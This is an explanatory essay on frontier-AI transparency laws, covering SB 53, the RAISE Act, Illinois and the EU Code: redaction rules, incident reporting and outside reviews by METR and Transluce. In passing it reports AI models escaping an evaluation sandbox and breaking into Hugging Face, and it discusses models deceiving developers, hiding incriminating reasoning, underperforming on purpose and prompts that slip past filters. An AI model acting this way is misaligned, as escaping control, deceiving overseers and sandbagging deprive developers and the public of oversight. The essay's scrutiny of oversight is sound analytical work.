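- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their frontier AI framework

The framework is a separate public document in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds it uses and how it protects model weights. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

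SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The report doesn't have to cover biased answers, privacy or a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user.

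The law requires only summaries and sets no minimum length. It doesn't require test questions, individual scores or the sources of training data, which are the subject of AB 2013. Suppose that a large developer wrote:

> We tested whether the model could help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape our control. It stayed below every threshold in our framework. One outside evaluator spent two weeks testing its cyber abilities.

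This might be enough if the developer added a sentence about the remaining steps in its framework. But readers would not learn which tests the developer used, how the model scored or how hard testers tried to get the best performance from it. For a developer that already publishes as much as Anthropic does, SB 53 mainly turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently.

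### The redaction rule

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact any document it publishes to comply with these requirements. The redaction must be "necessary" to comply with another law or to protect one of the following:

- the developer's trade secrets
- the developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and the need to keep test questions out of future training data are not permitted grounds for redaction. A developer would rarely need the last one, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose the questions. Personal privacy is a ground only where another law protects the information. The first two permitted grounds cover only the developer's own secrets and security, so a promise of confidentiality to an outside tester does not by itself justify a redaction.

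The law doesn't define "necessary". On an ordinary reading, a developer can't remove a whole page if removing one line would protect the same interest. But the developer decides what is necessary and doesn't need anyone's permission before publishing.

A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years. An investigator could later check whether the redaction was justified, but no one routinely sees the original.

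Two notices for the same imaginary biological evaluation show how much can depend on the wording. The developer has tested whether its model can find mistakes in dangerous laboratory work, using equal numbers of questions on eight topics. It publishes five topic scores and removes three. An informative notice might read:

> We removed the names and scores of three of the eight topics. Publishing them would show where the model's advice is most reliable, which could endanger public safety. The overall score of 62% includes all eight topics. Two of the removed scores exceeded the warning level in our framework, and we explain below why we still decided to release the model.

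An empty notice might read:

> Portions of this section have been redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and/or national security.

The informative notice states what kind of detail was removed and gives one reason. Readers can question that reason, for example by asking whether the developer could have published the three scores without the topic names. They also know that the missing results count against the developer's conclusion. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the kind of detail it redacted and give a reason, but not to say how the redaction affects its conclusion.

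The empty notice only copies the law's list of grounds. California's attorney general could argue that it breaks the law, because describing the type of detail redacted would not have endangered anyone. The developer might reply that its duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That would be a weak defense, but no court appears to have ruled on how specific a notice must be.

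The developer also has to consider what readers can calculate. If the five published scores average 50%, the three missing ones must average:

(8 × 62 − 5 × 50) ÷ 3 = 246 ÷ 3 = 82%

This leak is probably harmless and even useful, because readers learn that the model is much better at the hidden topics while an attacker still doesn't know what they are. The same calculation would have been a bigger problem if the developer had published the topic names and removed only the scores.

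A larger weakness is that a developer can avoid the rule by writing a shorter summary. If the summary never mentions the eight topics, the developer has nothing to redact, explain or keep for five years. A developer that publishes a detailed report with three marked gaps may therefore look more secretive than one that publishes a single vague paragraph. The law's ban on misleading statements is the main limit on such omissions. A developer that left out the high scores and wrote that its model had "shown no worrying ability in biology" could be liable for that sentence.

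### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from SB 53 than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same seven facts and the same summaries as SB 53, and its wording on redactions is almost the same.

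New York will be stricter in other ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it, so the public will know which companies accept that the law covers them. The office can also write rules and may consider further publication requirements. For example, it could require a standard form for redaction notices. Unlike California's law, the New York act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

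Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. The act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so developers apparently have to publish them from 2027. The reports' risk summaries must be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies, although the act doesn't prescribe a common format.

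The Illinois act has the same redaction rule, but its auditor can see the unredacted versions. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the rule, so it could decide that a redaction was unnecessary. The developer must publish a summary of the audit's findings and a copy of the auditor's report, which it can redact on the same grounds.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under Measure 10.2, these companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms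 from such models. The summary of a model report includes a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice lets companies remove material whose publication would make their safeguards less effective, as well as "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets", and companies don't have to mark or explain each removal. The public therefore has weaker rights than in California, though the EU's AI Office receives a fuller report. The Code's transparency chapter recommends that developers publish their technical documentation but doesn't require it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

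| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Published July 2025; AI Act enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Public account of risks | Summaries with each new model | Same as California | Same, but machine-readable | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
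| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain removals? | Yes, as far as possible | Yes, as far as possible | Yes, as far as possible | No |
| Who routinely sees more than the public? | Nobody sees the redacted material | Nobody sees the redacted material | The auditor | The AI Office |
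| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The biggest companies face much larger fines in the EU than in California. For one violation, California could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue at most $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California could seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would need 600 maximum penalties to reach the same total.

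### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal law could replace all three state laws but hasn't yet. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone can't repeal a state law, so either the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law.

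Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. If one did, its effect on transparency would depend on whether it required public reporting. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

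### What the first year of SB 53 produced

Nobody appears to have published a count of the redactions developers have marked under SB 53. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because a developer can omit a detail from its summary without marking the omission. A better study would compare each summary with the developer's internal test results, but outsiders don't have those.

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied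 that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

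SB 53 helped somewhat here, because it had made OpenAI's published commitments binding and outsiders could compare them with the model's safety report. But outsiders could not settle the dispute, which depended partly on evidence inside the company. The case also points to a bad incentive, since a large developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one too vague to violate.

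A more serious test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state agreed.

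The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

KQED attributes the gap partly to an exemption for safety evaluations, but that exemption applies only to the fourth situation, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. The larger obstacle was the amount of harm required, since no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from the break-in have come to light.

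A broader definition might not have informed the public either. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get only an annual report with anonymized, combined information. People learned about the July incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

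In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had lobbied against. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors and improve the company's standing with regulators. These possible benefits to OpenAI aren't a reason to reject better incident reporting.

At the end of September, the California attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain material that no public report contains, so it is a more powerful tool than SB 53's summaries, but this one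 came more than two months after the break-in.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have sued anyone under SB 53. His office may need more technical staff to judge a disputed evaluation or redaction. Hirst and Hossain, two lawyers who follow the state's AI laws, report that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

The most thorough study of how California should implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* identifies several decisions that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks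 should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

They call the law a critical first step, but want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Singer helped write the California report that first proposed the approach, and other contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Their call for better verification is more persuasive because they have little interest in making the law look weak.

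### Whether anyone checks the reports

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it relies heavily on trusting developers and requires little routine verification. No outsider has to check a developer's summary against its test results, or a redacted page against the original. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risks, but developers write those summaries too. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as crucial because they will check whether companies follow their own standards.

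Supporters can reply that a developer takes a legal risk if it lies. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules give a developer's lawyers a reason to check the report before publication, and a single email contradicting the published conclusion could become important evidence.

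The ban doesn't apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest developer with a badly designed test would probably not be liable. That exception is fair, but it means the ban does little to uncover honest mistakes. The ban may also encourage vagueness, because a statement like "we found the risk acceptable" is much harder to contradict than a precise score.

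Whistleblowers can help expose dishonest redactions. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who knew that a developer had redacted a bad result merely to avoid embarrassment could report it as a violation. If the employee showed that the report contributed to a later dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

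Critics think these protections cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, so the narrow definition matters most when they want to report a danger that breaks no law.

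The list of protected recipients may be a bigger problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. Duball reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and that one of them confirmed having been its contact with two outside evaluators. Whatever happened in that case, SB 53 does not list outside evaluators or journalists as protected recipients. An employee who discovers a misleading summary is safest going to the attorney general, who may know less about the test than an evaluator would.

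AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense of passing SB 53 without audits in 2025, but a weaker reason to leave audits out permanently, because an auditor checks every year, while liability and whistleblowers work only after somebody suspects a problem.

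The Illinois audits won't fill the whole gap either, because they will cover compliance. A developer could pass with a poor biological test as long as it followed its framework and summarized the results accurately. Recognizing a poor test requires subject knowledge and details of how the test worked, which a summary that meets the legal minimum may not include.

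## Sharing withheld detail with regulators, evaluators and auditors

A developer can show the details of a test to people who can judge it without publishing them to everyone. ISED recommends this practice, called tiered disclosure, to anyone who evaluates AI models. Under its guidance, the public gets enough detail to understand a result, while governments and independent oversight bodies can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer of the tested model may need every detail of a weakness to repair it.

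### One biological test in three versions

In the earlier imaginary test of whether a model can find mistakes in dangerous laboratory work, the model scored 62% across eight topics. Suppose an outside evaluator wrote the questions and also found 200 requests that got past the developer's biology filter.

| Detail | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method and overall score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
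| Scores by topic | Five of the eight, with a note explaining the gap | All eight | All eight |
| Questions and answer key | One harmless sample | All of them, under supervision | A few examples |
| Requests that got past the filter | Their existence, and whether the developer has repaired the filter | How many there are and how serious they are | Enough of them to make the repair |

The trusted body sees more of the test questions than the developer does, because a developer with all the questions might train on them, even by accident. A regulator can usually judge how serious an attack is without a working copy, so it sees less detail about the weakness than the developer does.

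The evaluator should also keep some of the 200 requests to itself. Suppose it sends the developer 40 and keeps 160. If the repaired filter stops 39 of the 40 but only 90 of the 160, the developer has mostly fixed the examples and left the underlying weakness in place.

Developers run many of the tests in a system card themselves, so they already have the full results. For those tests, the important question is whether anyone outside the company sees the three missing topic scores.

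### Confidential filings and government tests

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the public records law and told the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

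These protections are sensible, but the office may receive little information that needs them, because the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. If the imaginary model stayed inside the company, the state might learn only that the developer considered its biological risk acceptable.

The EU's AI Office receives the full Model Report behind any public summary, so its officials can compare the two and ask the company about any difference.

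Government testing institutes can put their own questions to a model, so they don't have to rely on the developer's scores. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US and UK institutes. Because such agreements are voluntary, the institutes can't use them to demand access to a model that a developer wants to withhold.

### A reviewer that read the unredacted report

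Developers have also begun to show unredacted reports to outside reviewers, who then publish their conclusions. In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what happened over the next two months.

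METR saw an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests.

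The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that overseers read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The public could not have prompted this correction, because the original answer was confidential.

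METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report. METR also assessed the redactions, which mostly concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. It considered whether the stated reasons for them were true, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It found the redactions reasonable.

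METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR could not publish the answers themselves, so readers have to trust its reading of them.

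### What later reviews found

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR agreed with all five on balance but had minor criticisms. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that a redaction labeled "public safety" should also have mentioned operational security. Under SB 53, nobody routinely checks redactions this way.

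A review published in May found a more serious problem. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. From METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the system card, the answers can be reconstructed as follows:

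- 11 employees said at first that it was unlikely.
- Four gave a different answer but changed it after Anthropic contacted them.
- One never directly answered the question.

The lowest answer on the survey form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The answer of an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. METR (2026) found the report's own evidence inadequate. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the months in which the public had used the model without automating any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey.

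Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews but didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow the developer only to redact confidential information, not to veto a review.

### When the redactions cover the main evidence

In the early reviews, METR thought the redacted passages mattered little to most of its conclusions. That changed in November 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and had interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

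METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

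Anthropic's reason for withholding the detail is plausible, since a description of how a lab doubled its pace might help rivals do the same. If faster AI development is itself dangerous, publishing that description could also harm the public. But without that description, the public has to take an important finding largely on trust.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

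The public version gave the speedup only as less than two, so readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or, as it actually was, 1.97. Publishing "roughly two" would have told rivals almost nothing about Anthropic's methods. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without this outside review, the public would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

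### What an evaluator does with a weakness it finds

An evaluator that finds a way past a safeguard has to decide whom to tell and when. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that nearly everyone considers undesirable, that could meaningfully help malicious people in the near term, and that the developer can feasibly fix. When Transluce finds one, it generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally tells the public within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the weakness. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

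Transluce sets no deadline for behavioral flaws, which include flattery, manipulation, deception and poor responses to people in mental distress. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect users. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, parents may benefit from knowing immediately, and an attacker gains little.

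In the biological example, the 200 requests would probably count as a security vulnerability. If the evaluator also found that the model gave overconfident advice about ordinary laboratory work, that would be a behavioral flaw, and the evaluator could publish the finding immediately.

The requirement that a fix exists makes some cases hard to classify. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, as security vulnerabilities. But safeguards that learn from examples can rarely be fixed completely, so a developer could dispute the label. Transluce also makes an exception for information whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when people have already downloaded the model's weights and nobody can repair their copies. The public might then never learn the details, although Transluce could still announce that a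 serious weakness exists.

Another exception lets confidentiality agreements override the 60-day limit. Evaluators with deep access to a company may have to sign such agreements, which could leave them less free to publish than evaluators with less access.

### Who controls the reviewer

Transluce accepted restrictions of this kind in November 2026, when it agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining the company's alignment tests. It published the main terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions.

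The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. SB 53 doesn't require public reports on those models either, so this restriction removes one of the few other ways the public might learn about them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a useful check on managers but is part of the organization under review.

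OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as the other participants. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the program falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, but agrees the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

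Even an unpaid reviewer depends on the developer for future access, and so has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record suggests that this doesn't prevent criticism, since METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and later got more access. But one evaluator's conduct is a poor guide to how a commercial auditor would behave if its client could replace it. Illinois will face this problem from 2028, when its new law requires developers to hire auditors.

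### Expertise and leaks

An independent reviewer may also lack the necessary knowledge. METR did not look closely at whether automated AI research is a good early warning for automation in other sciences, because it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. A state emergency office is unlikely to have more expertise in these fields. It could borrow specialists from a testing institute or a national laboratory, but it would then have to show them the confidential files.

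Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If six bodies each held the full report and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶). Regulators can reduce the damage from a leak by collecting only what they need. A regulator judging the biological test needs the topic scores and the experts' comments, but probably not the 200 requests.

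Developers can also let reviewers read documents on the company's premises. OpenAI, for example, is providing the devices and workspace for Transluce's staff. This keeps the files in one place, but the developer controls the equipment and could monitor what reviewers look at.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside review also depends on employees knowing what they can tell the reviewer. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe the violations.

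The researchers gave a different account, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

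Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an authorized investigation. METR's published findings don't settle the question. METR stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement covers what OpenAI let METR publish, not what OpenAI's employees could say in private.

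The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI about safety. Even justified dismissals could have this effect, because other employees can't tell what was allowed. A written list of what a contact may share would protect both sides.

OpenAI's new program has clearer rules, but they require Apollo's assessors to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI may not want the company to know about the call. Assessors therefore need a confidential way to hear from staff, at least about suspected violations of the law or OpenAI's safety commitments.

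### Four possible remedies

The weak points have different causes, so no single rule would fix them all:

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Published access terms | Readers could see who controlled the staff, the access and the redactions | Informal pressure, and terms that are public but bad |
| Independence rules | Reviewers would have less to gain from a favorable verdict | Dependence on the developer for access |
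| A statement about contrary evidence | Readers would know whether the hidden material counts against the conclusion | The need to trust the reviewer |
| Expiry dates for redactions | Secrecy would end when its reason did | Details that are always dangerous |

Published terms are the easiest to adopt. OpenAI has shared information about the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent evaluations. A list of refused requests is especially useful because it shows readers what the reviewer wanted to check but couldn't.

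Independence rules could do more than bar reviewers from taking payment from developers. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Under a stricter rule, a regulator would choose the reviewer from a list of qualified organizations and pay it from a fee charged to all large developers. This would prevent a developer from picking the most sympathetic reviewer, but there may be too few qualified organizations for it to work well yet.

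METR and Transluce have both kept the right to say whether redactions affected their conclusions. That is valuable, but it doesn't tell readers which way the hidden evidence points. A reviewer could be more specific by choosing one of these statements:

- The redacted evidence did not affect our conclusion.
- The redacted evidence supports the developer's conclusion.
- Some of the redacted evidence counts against the developer's conclusion.

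None of these statements would help a rival or an attacker much. Reviewers should have to include one every time, so that readers don't have to guess what a missing statement means. Such a statement would also have helped with the August risk report, where the private version contained more reason for concern than the public one.

Expiry dates would suit commercial secrets best. In 2025, Anthropic redacted details of how it had trained Opus 4. Those details are probably worth less to its rivals now that it has released several newer generations of models. A developer could set a date or an event that ends each redaction. For example, it could disclose a training method after 18 months, and the three biology scores once the filter is repaired. For weapons information, it could set no date and instead have an expert check every few years that the danger remains.

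Under SB 53, a developer could delete the unredacted original once the five-year retention period ends, making the secrecy permanent. California could prevent this by requiring the developer, before then, either to publish the information or to give a new reason for withholding it and keep the original.
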